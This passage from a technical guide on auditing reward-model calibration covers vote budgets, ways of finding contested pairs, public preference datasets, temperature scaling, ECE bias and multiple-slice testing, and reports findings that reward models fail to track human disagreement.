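V_pairs is the variance of the true calibration error from pair to pair. V_votes is the variance of a single vote, which is p(1 − p) for a pair with true support p, averaged over the pairs. With a total budget of B votes, N = B/K, so

variance = (K × V_pairs + V_votes) / B.

Raising K makes the first term larger and does nothing to the second, so one vote per pair is the best choice. For example, suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 20 points, which makes V_pairs 0.04, and V_votes is 0.20. Then 1,000 votes give these results:

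| Raters per pair | Pairs covered | Standard error of the slice's average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1.5 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.0 points |
| 10 | 100 | 2.4 points |

The design with five raters per pair would need 1,667 votes to match the precision of the design with one. A second rater on the same pair reduces only the noise in that pair's vote, but a rater on a new pair reduces both the noise from voting and the chance variation from which pairs were sampled.

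The formula ignores the cost of finding and sorting extra pairs. If each pair costs as much as c votes, the best number of raters per pair is the square root of c × V_votes / V_pairs. With the figures above and c = 1, that is about two. The votes must also come from many different people. Suppose raters differ by a standard deviation of 10 points in how often they agree with the reward model, perhaps because some prefer long answers, which the model also scores highly. An estimate from 1,000 pairs with one vote each then has a standard error of about 1.7 points with 200 raters and 3.5 points with ten. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that accounting for differences between raters makes results less statistically significant, so evaluations need larger budgets than simpler calculations suggest. Estimating those differences requires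 a persistent identifier for each rater, which public benchmarks often leave out.

Evidence from other kinds of evaluation also favours collecting one label per item when estimating averages. Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Don't Label Twice*, prove that the best way to find the more accurate of two classifiers is to label more samples once each rather than fewer samples several times. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), rating each document once gave consistently more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

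Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Forest vs Tree*. They looked for the smallest number of votes that makes an evaluation reproducible while accounting for human disagreement, and it almost always involved more than ten raters per item. But the best design depended on the metric, and extra raters helped most with metrics sensitive to the full distribution of responses. A single vote per pair can estimate average support across a slice, but it cannot show whether support was 60% on every pair or 100% on some and 20% on others.

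### How many votes identify a contested pair

Three votes give an auditor very little evidence about whether a particular pair is contested. When 60% of people prefer response A, three raters will all agree 28% of the time, and a majority of them will choose B 35% of the time. The standard error of the vote share is 28 percentage points.

To see what this does to a slice, suppose 20% of pairs have a 60/40 split and the other 80% have a 90/10 split. The auditor wants to find the 60/40 pairs by counting dissenters:

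| Votes per pair | Dissenters needed to flag a pair | 60/40 pairs flagged | 90/10 pairs flagged | Share of flagged pairs that are really 60/40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 72% | 27% | 40% |
| 5 | 2 | 58% | 8% | 64% |
| 10 | 3 | 82% | 7% | 75% |

With three votes per pair, most pairs that look contested are clear ones where one person happened to dissent. Ten votes make contested pairs much easier to identify. Distinguishing a 60/40 split from an even one is harder, because even with 100 votes the margin of error is about ten points either way.

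An auditor who uses the same votes to pick contested pairs and to measure calibration will also make a well-calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose 90% of raters would prefer the same response in each pair, and the auditor keeps only the pairs on which three sampled raters disagreed. In those pairs, the popular response gets 63% of the votes on average, so a model that correctly predicts 0.90 seems overconfident by 27 points. The auditor can avoid this by using some raters' votes to choose the pairs and other raters' votes to test the model.

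An auditor with a budget of 3,000 votes could split it between both purposes. Collecting one vote on each of 2,000 pairs would be enough for eight separate slices of 250 pairs, each with a standard error of about three points. The other 1,000 votes could go to 100 pairs with ten raters each. The auditor would use five of the votes on each pair to sort the pairs and the other five to test the model's predictions on them.

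### Ways of asking

A forced choice between A and B records exactly the event whose probability the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. But people with no preference must still pick one, and may choose whichever response came first. Randomising the order stops this from favouring one response overall, though it doesn't remove the noise.

If raters can declare a tie, the auditor has to decide how to count ties. Suppose 45 of 100 people choose A, 25 choose B and 30 call it a tie. Counting each tie as half a vote for each side gives A 60% support, and dropping the ties gives A 64%. Dropping ties makes close pairs look more decisive because it removes the votes of people who found the responses equally good. Ties can make up a large share of the data. In MultiPref, they are 26% of the annotations according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which ignores them in both training and evaluation. An auditor should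 report results both with ties split and with ties dropped.

Asking raters how strongly they prefer a response helps separate indifference from conflict, but raters use such scales differently. PRISM's participants placed each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the software converted the position to a score from 1 to 100 that they didn't see. Kirk and colleagues chose ratings because they can be converted to rankings, but not the reverse. They acknowledge that rating is more demanding for participants and that scores are harder to compare between people. Strength ratings are most useful for sorting pairs, while which response the rater chose is safer to compare with a predicted probability.

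Padmakumar and colleagues asked annotators to estimate other people's preferences, with a question that began, "If you asked 10 people, how many would prefer answer A", and averaged three annotators' replies. An annotator who prefers A can still answer that only two in ten people would. One such estimate may be much more informative than one vote. If estimates are typically off by 20 percentage points in unrelated directions, averaging three of them is about as precise as polling 18 people on a pair where the true split is 60/40.

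Three annotators from similar backgrounds could all misjudge an unfamiliar group in the same way, and averaging their guesses wouldn't correct the error. The paper says that evidence favours this question over direct votes, but its own experiment doesn't compare the two. Before relying on such guesses, an auditor should collect 20 or more real votes on a subset of the pairs and check whether the guesses match them, especially in the slices where disagreement matters most.

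### Repeating questions to measure inconsistency

A 60/40 split may come partly from people who would answer differently on another day, as the inconsistent PRISM ratings described earlier show. Asking the same raters some of the questions again helps measure how much of the split comes from this inconsistency.

When raters split 60/40 on a pair, two different raters give the same answer 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If every rater has a settled opinion, each will give the same answer when asked twice. If each rater instead answers at random with 60/40 odds, their two answers will also match only 52% of the time. Real data usually fall between these two cases.

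Repeated labels also give an estimate of the raters' error rate. Suppose raters match their earlier answers 82% of the time. If their opinions are stable and their slips are independent, this implies a slip rate of 10%, because 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. A recorded preference of 60% would then be 62.5% without slips, and a recorded 90% would be 100%. A reward model that predicts 0.99 on pairs with a recorded 90% would look overconfident against the votes, though it would be nearly right about people's settled opinions. The auditor should decide beforehand whether the model is meant to predict recorded votes or settled opinions.

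Two hundred repeats are enough to estimate a consistency rate of 82% to within about three points. The repeats should come days after the original questions, because raters who remember their first answer will look more consistent than they are. Swapping the order of the two responses the second time also shows whether a rater is choosing by position.

### What public datasets can supply

Several public datasets contain human votes that an auditor can reuse. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced *Preference Proxy Evaluations* (PPE), a benchmark that contains pairs from Chatbot Arena. Community Alignment comes from the *Algorithmic Monoculture* paper.

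| Dataset | Size | Votes per pair | Slices it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 10,461 pairs | 4 | Expertise, divided votes |
| HelpSteer2, unfiltered | About 12,000 pairs | 3–5 | Divided votes |
| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs | 3, after filtering | Science, code, 13 languages besides English |
| PRISM | 27,172 rated sets of responses | 1 | Background, individual raters, controversial topics |
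| PPE, Chatbot Arena pairs | 16,038 pairs | 1 | Task, language |
| Community Alignment | 233,319 comparisons | At least 10 on 2,582 sets | Country, language, values |

Many developers train reward models on these same datasets, and a model can look well calibrated on pairs it has already seen, so an auditor should first check for overlap. Padmakumar and colleagues evaluated their reward model separately on the datasets used to train it and on two new ones, and its predictions matched people's preferences much less closely on the new ones.

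MultiPref has two votes per pair from crowdworkers and two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field, so an auditor can compare experts with other raters on the same pairs. It also records how long each annotation took. Four votes are too few to classify a single pair reliably, as the calculations above show. The pairs come from only 5,323 prompts, so estimates of uncertainty should treat pairs with the same prompt as related.

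The unfiltered version of HelpSteer2, which Zhang and colleagues released with *Diverging Preferences*, is the one to use. Because annotators scored each response separately, the auditor has to work out preferences from the difference between scores and treat equal scores as ties. Even this version lacks code and non-English prompts.

HelpSteer3 fills that gap with specialist annotators, but its filter removes many contested pairs. Annotators answered on a six-step scale from "much better" for one response to "much better" for the other, with no tie option. The team filtered the votes much as for HelpSteer2, with the same two-point limit. A pair with two votes of "slightly better" for A and one for B would survive, but not if the two votes for A were "better". The team also removed potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so the data can't be used to audit refusals of dangerous requests.

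Comparisons between HelpSteer3's slices also need care, because the annotators came from two companies. One company's annotators worked on the general, science and code prompts. The other's worked on the multilingual prompts and were more hedged in their judgements. Wang and colleagues suggest that the first company may have trained its annotators to judge more strongly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. An auditor who found that calibration differed between code and Chinese prompts couldn't tell from these data alone whether the language or the annotators caused the difference.

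PRISM links the ratings of 1,500 people to detailed profiles, including age, ethnicity, religion and country. Participants were asked to hold some conversations about their values, some about controversial subjects and some about anything they liked, and these categories can serve as rough prompt slices without further labelling. But each person judged responses to their own prompts, so differences between groups may reflect what they asked as well as what they prefer. All participants were English-speaking crowdworkers. The language models had instructions to keep responses to 50 words or fewer, so PRISM is a poor choice for testing length bias.

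PPE's votes come from 6,120 people and cover over 121 languages, but the counts drop quickly, from 8,842 prompts in English to 1,823 in Chinese and 321 in Japanese. Its task categories overlap, and it excludes potentially harmful conversations. Kirk and colleagues describe Chatbot Arena's users as a narrow community focused on coding and other tasks. PPE's measures of confidence concern the ranking of the 20 language models that wrote the responses, so an auditor who wants calibration on individual pairs has to compute it from the votes.

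PPE is also useful when the target is correctness. It includes 2,555 prompts with 32 responses each, and automatic checks mark every response right or wrong. PPE generally excludes prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a language model's responses were correct. Because the remaining prompts are of moderate difficulty for those models, a calibration error measured on them may not apply to ordinary requests.

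Community Alignment is the only one of these datasets with ten or more votes on thousands of prompts. Its annotators come from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. In each comparison, the annotator picked the best of four responses, so the data contain no direct vote between two responses that both lost. Among people who chose either response A or response B, the share who chose A is a fair substitute for a direct vote only if the other two responses didn't affect how people divided between A and B.

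When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four responses independently from one language model, 60–80% of the sets contained no response that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values, so people who prefer such responses could not show it. For the Community Alignment dataset, they therefore asked a model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. This exposes disagreements that other datasets miss, but makes them more common than in ordinary use. An auditor can use pairs from this dataset to find groups whose preferences the reward model predicts badly, then measure how much that matters on responses from the policy.

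## Computing calibration within each slice

Once an auditor has chosen the slices and collected the votes, computing calibration takes a few lines of code. It is harder to prepare the probabilities so that an arbitrary feature of the scores doesn't look like an error, and to work out how much of a slice's apparent error is due to chance.

### Turning margins into probabilities

For each pair of responses, the auditor subtracts one score from the other and converts the margin into a probability with the Bradley–Terry formula. The formula doesn't apply to the outputs of every reward model, so when Thies and colleagues measured calibration on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, they left out two models trained with quantile regression.

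Even in a Bradley–Terry model, the overall size of the margins is partly an accident of when training stopped, and developers sometimes rescale the scores afterwards. An auditor can correct for this by dividing every margin by a single number, the temperature T:

predicted probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin/T)).

The best T gives the lowest average penalty on held-out pairs, which should be in neither the training data nor the audit. A temperature of 2 halves every margin, so a margin of 1.4 implies a probability of 0.67 instead of 0.80. A small sample is enough because T is the only number to estimate. With 500 pairs and margins of around 1.5, the standard error of T is roughly 8%.

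The auditor should report the temperature T as a finding, because reinforcement learning normally uses the raw scores. A temperature of 2 means the raw margins are about twice as large as they should be, given people's choices. Thies and colleagues don't describe a temperature step, so their comparison of reward models may partly reflect differences in scale.

All slices should share the same temperature. Fitting a separate temperature for each slice is a possible way to fix miscalibration, but doing so when measuring it would remove much of the error that the audit is meant to find.

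### Entering each pair in both orders

Preference datasets usually list the chosen response first. If the auditor computes the model's probability that the first response in each row is preferred, people will appear to have preferred that response 100% of the time, and the model will look under-confident at every level of confidence.

*RewardUQ* (2026), a framework for comparing methods of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, avoids this by entering each pair twice, once in each order. If the model gives A a probability of 0.80 and the annotator chose A, the pair contributes a prediction of 0.80 that came true and a prediction of 0.20 that didn't.

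The doubled data contain no new information, so standard errors should still use the original number of pairs. Every bin above 0.5 has a mirror image below it, so ten bins between 0 and 1 give only five independent comparisons. The average prediction and the average outcome are both exactly 0.5, so the overall gap between them is always zero, however bad the model is.

To measure overconfidence, the auditor can instead put the higher-scored response first in each pair. Confidence is then the larger of the two probabilities, and agreement is the share of votes for the higher-scored response. If several people judged a pair, each vote counts separately.

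When a slice is defined by a difference between the two responses, such as length, each pair needs to be ordered by that difference instead of with the favourite first. In the earlier example, a reward model added 0.8 to the margin of longer responses. It was overconfident by 6 points when the longer response was clearly better and under-confident by 11 points when the shorter one was. With the favourite first, these errors have opposite signs and partly cancel. Putting the longer response first in every pair prevents this, because both errors then appear as too much probability for the longer response.

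*A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* (2026), which studies bias in language models that judge pairs of responses, puts the responses in each pair in a fixed order before defining its groups. The order doesn't depend on the votes or the predictions. It can be, for example, the alphabetical order of the models that wrote the responses. A pair therefore stays in the same group even if a later correction changes which response the judge favours.

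### A worked audit

A hypothetical audit covers 1,450 pairs in three slices, with one vote per pair. The auditor fitted the temperature on a separate set of mostly factual questions.

| Slice | Pairs | Mean confidence | Observed agreement | Signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.86 | −1 point |
| Creative writing | 300 | 0.78 | 0.62 | +16 points |
| Political questions | 150 | 0.80 | 0.55 | +25 points |
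| All | 1,450 | 0.83 | 0.78 | +5 points |

The signed gap is the mean confidence minus the observed agreement. It is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. The overall gap is only 5 points because factual questions make up more than two-thirds of the pairs, but the model is overconfident by 25 points on political questions.

The gaps depend somewhat on which data the auditor used to fit the temperature. If that data had contained the same mix of slices as the audit, the best temperature would have been about 1.2 times as high, assuming every pair has its slice's average confidence. The gaps would then have been about −5, +12 and +21 points, and the overall gap about 1 point. The difference between the political and factual gaps is 26 points either way. Differences between slices are therefore more stable than any slice's own gap, and an audit should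 state what the fitting data contained.

A signed gap can still hide errors that cancel within a slice. To look for them, the auditor sorts the slice's pairs by confidence, divides them into bins, and compares confidence with agreement in each bin. The 150 political pairs might divide like this:

| Bin | Pairs | Mean confidence | Chose the favourite | Observed agreement | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
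| 1 | 30 | 0.62 | 15 | 0.50 | 12 points |
| 2 | 30 | 0.73 | 16 | 0.53 | 20 points |
| 3 | 30 | 0.81 | 17 | 0.57 | 24 points |
| 4 | 30 | 0.89 | 17 | 0.57 | 32 points |
| 5 | 30 | 0.95 | 18 | 0.60 | 35 points |

A reliability diagram plots these figures, with confidence on the horizontal axis and agreement on the vertical axis. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Here they form a nearly flat line below it, so agreement rises only slightly with confidence. If the auditor enters each pair in both orders, the diagram also has a left half, where an overconfident model's points lie above the diagonal. *RewardUQ* describes the resulting curve as flat for an overconfident model and S-shaped for an underconfident one.

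Each slice needs its own diagram, with the number of pairs and an error bar for each point. In this example, a bin's agreement has a standard error of about 9 points, so the small rises from one bin to the next could easily be due to chance.

The expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |mean confidence − observed agreement|.

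For the political slice, the ECE is the average of the five gaps, or 0.25. This equals the signed gap because every bin is overconfident. If some bins were underconfident instead, the ECE would be larger than the signed gap, so comparing the two shows whether errors cancel between bins.

### What the ECE misses

The ECE ignores errors that cancel inside a bin, even when it is computed within a single topic. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, give an example from a system that predicts whether a language model's answer is correct. They had calibrated it separately for each topic. Among computer-security answers that it gave a 70–80% chance of being correct, its mean confidence was 76.1%, and 74.7% were correct. But when the language model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only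 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. The mean confidence was about 76% in both groups.

A low ECE also doesn't show that the predictions are useful. A reward model that gives every response a 0.50 chance of beating any other has an ECE of zero when each pair appears in both orders, because the first response wins exactly half the time. A more realistic model could give the response it scores higher a 0.86 probability of winning on every factual question. Its ECE on those questions would be zero if people preferred that response 86% of the time, even though its probabilities would be the same for obvious cases and close ones.

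The Brier score and the log loss do reward a model for telling such cases apart. If p is the predicted probability of a response and y is 1 when the person chose it and 0 otherwise, then

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

log loss = average of −[y × ln p + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)].

Bradley–Terry training minimises the log loss. Both measures are proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by giving the true probability. Neither requires bins, which is one reason Li (2026), in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*, prefers them to the ECE for comparing panels of automated judges.

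The Brier score and log loss differ mainly in how they treat confident mistakes. A single vote can add at most 1 to the Brier total, but log loss has no upper limit, so a few extreme predictions can dominate the result for a small slice. Li limits probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which caps the log loss for one vote at 6.9. An auditor who sets such a limit should report it, since it can affect the result.

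Both scores combine miscalibration with disagreement among people, so a contested slice scores worse even when the model is perfectly calibrated. If every pair in a slice has the same confidence, the Brier score separates neatly into a(1 − a), where a is the observed agreement, and the squared gap:

| Slice | Brier score | Part due to divided votes | Part due to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 0.121 | 0.120 | 0.000 |
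| Creative writing | 0.261 | 0.236 | 0.026 |
| Political questions | 0.310 | 0.248 | 0.063 |

The political slice scores 0.19 worse than the factual one, but only a third of that difference comes from miscalibration. A better model could reduce the "divided votes" part too, if it could distinguish close pairs from the rest. These scores are more useful for comparing two models on the same slice than for comparing slices.

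### Standard errors and sample sizes

The standard error of a slice's agreement rate a is approximately √(a(1 − a)/n), where n is the number of pairs in the slice. It is 2.8 points for creative writing, 4.1 for political questions and 1.1 for factual questions. The gaps for creative writing and political questions are about six standard errors from zero, far more than chance would plausibly produce, while the factual gap is smaller than its standard error. The 95% interval for the political gap runs from about 17 to 33 points, so the model is seriously overconfident on political questions, but the exact size of the gap is uncertain.

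An auditor can use the same formula to work out how many pairs a slice needs. At 70% agreement, about 80 pairs give a 95% interval of ±10 points, about 320 give ±5, and about 900 give ±3. Many slices have fewer than 900 pairs, so differences of two or three points between them are usually within sampling error.

These formulas assume the pairs are independent, but pairs that share a prompt often aren't independent. MT-Bench, one of the datasets in *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE*, has 709 comparisons from only 80 questions. Suppose the 150 political pairs came from 50 prompts with three pairs each, and errors on pairs with the same prompt had a correlation of 0.3. The standard error would then rise by a factor of √1.6, from 4.1 to 5.1 points.

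A bootstrap by prompt accounts for the correlation between pairs from the same prompt without requiring an estimate of it. The auditor draws 50 times with replacement from the 50 prompts, so some appear more than once and others not at all, and includes all of a prompt's pairs each time it is drawn. The auditor then recalculates the signed gap, repeats the process a few thousand times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. Pairs from one prompt also should not appear in both the data used to fit the temperature and the data used for the audit.

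### Why the ECE is too high in small slices

The bootstrap is less suitable for the ECE, which is biased upward as well as subject to random variation. In a bin of ten pairs, observed agreement will usually differ by chance from even a correct prediction. Because the ECE uses the absolute size of each bin's gap, chance differences in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. Resampling adds more chance variation, which pushes the average ECE even higher.

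If the true probability in a bin is p and the bin has m pairs, the average size of the chance gap is about 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m). With ten equally full bins and confidence spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, a perfectly calibrated reward model would have these results:

| Pairs in the slice | Pairs per bin | Average ECE when calibration is perfect |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 300 | 30 | 0.06 |
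| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

Roelofs, Cain and colleagues demonstrated the problem in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) by simulating a perfectly calibrated image classifier. Its estimated calibration error was consistently large in samples of 200 cases divided into 15 bins.

Disagreement among people increases this bias, because p(1 − p) is largest near an even split. With 100 pairs in ten bins, a perfectly calibrated model has an average ECE of about 0.06 if all its predictions are near 0.95, but about 0.13 if they are near 0.55. Slices where people disagree more would therefore look worse calibrated even if the model were perfectly calibrated on every slice. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) found a similar effect among image classifiers, where the number of bins determined whether more accurate models appeared better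 or worse calibrated.

Using fewer bins reduces noise but lets more errors cancel within each bin. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, derive a number of bins that balances the two effects. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number grows with the sample size, and that bins with equal numbers of cases produced less bias than bins of equal width, which is a good reason to fill the bins equally in a small slice.

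One proposed method chooses the number of bins automatically, starting with two and adding more as long as observed agreement keeps rising from each bin to the next. In its original tests on ten image classifiers, it picked the best way to recalibrate the classifier seven times, compared with three for the standard ECE. But the method assumes that agreement rises with confidence. On a contested slice like the political one, where agreement barely rises, it may stop at two or three bins and miss errors that cancel out within each bin.

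The auditor can also subtract the expected noise. On average, the squared gap in a bin is too large by the variance of the observed agreement a, which the auditor can estimate from the bin's m choices as a(1 − a)/(m − 1). If nine of ten people chose the favourite in a bin where the prediction was 0.75, the squared gap is 0.0225 and the estimated noise is 0.0100, which leaves 0.0125. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) studies an estimator that makes this kind of correction. The estimator's remaining bias comes mostly from differences between cases in the same bin.

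*V-ECE* (2026) avoids the upward bias by using separate data. An auditor could apply the idea by fitting a correction to half of a slice's pairs and measuring how much it improves predictions on the other half. A badly fitted correction lowers the estimated miscalibration, so this method can miss miscalibration but is unlikely to find it where there is none.

### Simulating a perfectly calibrated model

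The simplest safeguard is to estimate the ECE a perfectly calibrated model would have on the same slice. The auditor keeps the model's predicted probabilities and replaces the human votes with simulated ones. A response with a predicted probability of 0.80 wins the simulated vote 80% of the time. The auditor then computes the ECE with the same bins and repeats the process about 1,000 times.

In the hypothetical audit, with five equally full bins per slice, the simulated ECE would average about 0.05 on the political slice, 0.04 on creative writing and 0.02 on factual questions. The political slice's actual ECE of 0.25 is far above its baseline, but an ECE of 0.02 on factual questions would not be evidence of miscalibration. The auditor should report the 95th percentile of the simulated values alongside the average, because a calibrated model will exceed the average about half the time.

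If several pairs share a prompt, independent simulated votes will vary too little, and the baseline will be too strict. Keeping one pair per prompt avoids this but shrinks the sample. The auditor could also simulate correlated votes, but would need to estimate the correlation first.

### Testing many slices

The simulation can also correct for testing many slices at once. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model has a confidence of 0.80 on 40 separate slices of 150 pairs each. Each gap has a standard error of 3.3 points, and the largest of the 40 will be about 8 points on average.

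The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable false-alarm rate by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5% across 40 slices, each slice must be tested at the 0.125% level, which requires a gap of about 3.2 standard errors. Both large gaps in the worked audit would easily exceed that threshold. But the correction is stricter than necessary when slices overlap, since their gaps tend to rise and fall together.

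To account for overlap between slices, the auditor can compute every slice's gap in each simulated dataset, divide each gap by its standard error, and record the largest ratio. The 95th percentile of these maxima is the threshold. Each simulated vote must be the same in every slice that contains its pair, so that the simulation reproduces the overlap.

A less strict option, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices to 5%. The auditor ranks the 40 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/40. If the tenth is below 0.0125, for example, the auditor can flag at least the first ten slices. This suits an exploratory audit whose findings will be retested. The biggest measured gap tends to overstate the error in its slice, even when the error is real, so fresh pairs are also the best way to estimate the error's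 size.

### Measuring the worst slice

Some papers summarise calibration across slices by the error of the worst slice. The largest raw error would nearly always come from a tiny slice, because small samples produce the most extreme results. *Measuring multi-calibration* (Guy, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) solves this by dividing each slice's error by the noise expected in a slice of that size. In the paper's experiments, the measure was mostly noise without this step.

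To measure a slice's error without bins, they sort its cases by predicted probability and keep a running total of outcome minus prediction, divided by the number of cases in the slice. If the predictions are calibrated, the total stays near zero. If they are overconfident over some range, it falls steadily across that range. The slice's error, D, is the distance between the total's highest and lowest points, counting its starting point of zero. When the model is overconfident at every level, D is about the same as the size of the signed gap. When overconfidence in one range cancels under-confidence in another, D still measures the larger of the two.

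The expected noise in slice k is

σ_k = √(sum of p(1 − p)) / n_k,

where p is each prediction and n_k is the number of cases. The overall measure is the largest value of D_k × σ_0/σ_k, where σ_0 is the noise for the whole dataset. Multiplying by σ_0 returns the result to the scale of an ordinary calibration error.

In the worked audit, political questions have a D of about 0.25 and a σ of 0.033, which gives 7.7 noise units. Creative writing has 6.7, so political questions are the worst slice. The overall measure is about 0.075.

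A score in noise units mainly reflects how strong the evidence of miscalibration is. If the audit had 600 creative-writing pairs instead of 300, that slice would have the highest score, 9.5, although its gap would still be 16 points, compared with 25 for political questions. *A CALLM JUDGE IS A BETTER JUDGE* treats a score above 4.71 as strong evidence of miscalibration, equivalent to a cautious p-value of 0.00001. After the paper's correction, a 5.6% error related to response length exceeded that threshold on a dataset of 73,900 comparisons, while a 13.4% error related to position on MT-Bench's 709 comparisons did not. The paper sensibly reports errors in both percentages and noise units, because readers need the percentage to judge how serious an error is.

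The theoretical definition of multicalibration can also allow large errors in small groups. Fedorova and colleagues use a version that allows the average squared gap within a group to be as large as a chosen tolerance, α, divided by the group's share of the data. If α is 0.001, the typical error can be 10 percentage points for a group that makes up 10% of the data and 32 points for one that makes up 1%. A model could therefore meet the definition even though its predictions for the smaller group were almost useless. An auditor concerned about a particular small group should collect enough votes to measure its gap directly.

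### Common misreadings

Comparing raw scores between models is a mistake because their scales differ. One reward model might separate two responses by 6 points and another by 0.6, but if their fitted temperatures are 5 and 0.5, both give the higher-scoring response a 0.77 probability of being preferred.

Comparing the ECE of slices with different numbers of pairs is also misleading. An ECE of 0.10 on 100 poetry prompts matches the baseline expected from perfect calibration, but 0.04 on 10,000 coding prompts is about four times its baseline, so only the coding slice shows evidence of miscalibration. Sampling 100 of the coding pairs would make the sizes equal, but the slice with more divided votes would still tend to have the higher ECE, so it is better to compare each slice with its own simulated baseline.

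Finally, low accuracy doesn't imply miscalibration. If people agree with a reward model on 56% of poetry pairs and its mean confidence is 0.57, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 1 point. If they agree on 88% of coding pairs and its mean confidence is 0.97, it is overconfident by 9 points. A reader who saw only the accuracies might wrongly conclude that the model is worse calibrated on poetry.

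## What audits find on ambiguous and controversial prompts

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang et al., first posted October 2024) compares the margins reward models give to response pairs that annotators disagree on with the margins they give to pairs that annotators agree on. A smaller study by Padmakumar and colleagues (December 2024) looks at prompts that have several correct answers. Both found that reward models predict preferences poorly when people disagree. The models they tested are now old, and current reward models may do better or worse.

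### What annotators disagreed about

Zhang and colleagues counted a MultiPref pair as contested if annotators chose different winners and at least one of them rated their choice significantly better, not just slightly. A single dissenter is enough, as when three annotators slightly prefer response A and the fourth significantly prefers B. In HelpSteer2, the researchers treated a one-point difference between the two responses' scores as a slight preference and anything larger as a significant one.

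The shares given earlier, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, use this definition. They include strongly contested pairs, in which annotators had significant preferences for opposite responses. These make up 11% of all pairs in MultiPref and 15% in HelpSteer2.

The researchers found these causes of disagreement in 100 contested pairs from each dataset, often more than one per pair:

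| What annotators disagreed about | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which reading of the prompt to answer | 20% | 22% |
| Refusing for safety reasons | 16% | 0% |
| Claiming to be unable to do the task | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
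| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Ambiguous prompts account for about a fifth of the contested pairs in both datasets. Refusals are a factor in up to 45% of contested pairs in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data, but in no more than 8% in HelpSteer2. Results on HelpSteer2's contested pairs are therefore mostly about style and are weak evidence about controversial subjects. These shares are approximate, since with 100 pairs a figure of 20% has a margin of error of about eight points.

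Annotators can disagree about a refusal even when both responses push back on the prompt. For example, a MultiPref prompt asked why Latinos are privileged. One response said that Latinos, like anyone, can experience both privilege and oppression, while the other apologised and said the assumption was wrong. A reward model that had learned only to prefer refusals on such prompts would have no basis for choosing between them.

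### Reward models noticed ties but not disagreement

Zhang and colleagues trained separate reward models on each dataset, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model. They tested each one on 500 pairs it hadn't seen. On MultiPref, the Bradley–Terry models gave their higher-scoring response these average probabilities of being preferred:

| Training labels | Agreed pairs | Contested pairs | Pairs most annotators called a tie |
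|---|---|---|---|
| Majority winner | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Every annotator's label | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.58 |

Training on every label lowered confidence, but the model's confidence was nearly the same on contested pairs (0.663) as on agreed ones (0.669). The model trained on majority labels was slightly more confident on contested pairs (0.798) than on agreed ones (0.786). Both models were clearly less confident on ties, so their confidence partly reflected whether two responses were equally good, but not whether people disagreed about them.

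A likely reason is that the responses in a contested pair often differ greatly. One may be three times as long as the other, or one may comply while the other refuses. Shortcuts such as the length bias described earlier then produce a large margin even when annotators disagree.

The model trained on every label may be a real example of the cancelling errors in the first section's hypothetical audit. It matched 64.8% of individual annotators' labels, which is close to its average confidence. But it almost certainly matched a larger share on agreed pairs than on contested ones, so it was probably underconfident on the former and overconfident on the latter. The model trained on majority labels matched 66.3% of individual labels, but its average confidence was nearly 0.80 on both kinds of pair, so it was probably overconfident overall, not just on contested pairs.

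The researchers also trained a regression model on HelpSteer2 to predict the score that annotators gave each response. With aggregated labels, its average margin was 1.57 points on agreed pairs, 1.22 on contested pairs and 0.86 on ties. This model did distinguish contested pairs somewhat, but its margin rose to 1.34 on strongly contested pairs, where a smaller margin would have been more appropriate.

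### Margins as a way to find contested pairs

If margins shrank when people disagreed, developers could use the margins to find contested pairs without paying for more votes. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen strongly contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly chosen agreed pair. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The Bradley–Terry and regression models they trained scored between 0.44 and 0.49.

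Two larger public reward models did no better on MultiPref. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B scored 0.49. Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward scored 0.40, which means it gave the strongly contested pair the larger margin about 60% of the time. Skywork matched only 65% of annotators' labels, yet its average confidence was 0.84 on agreed pairs and 0.76 on ties.

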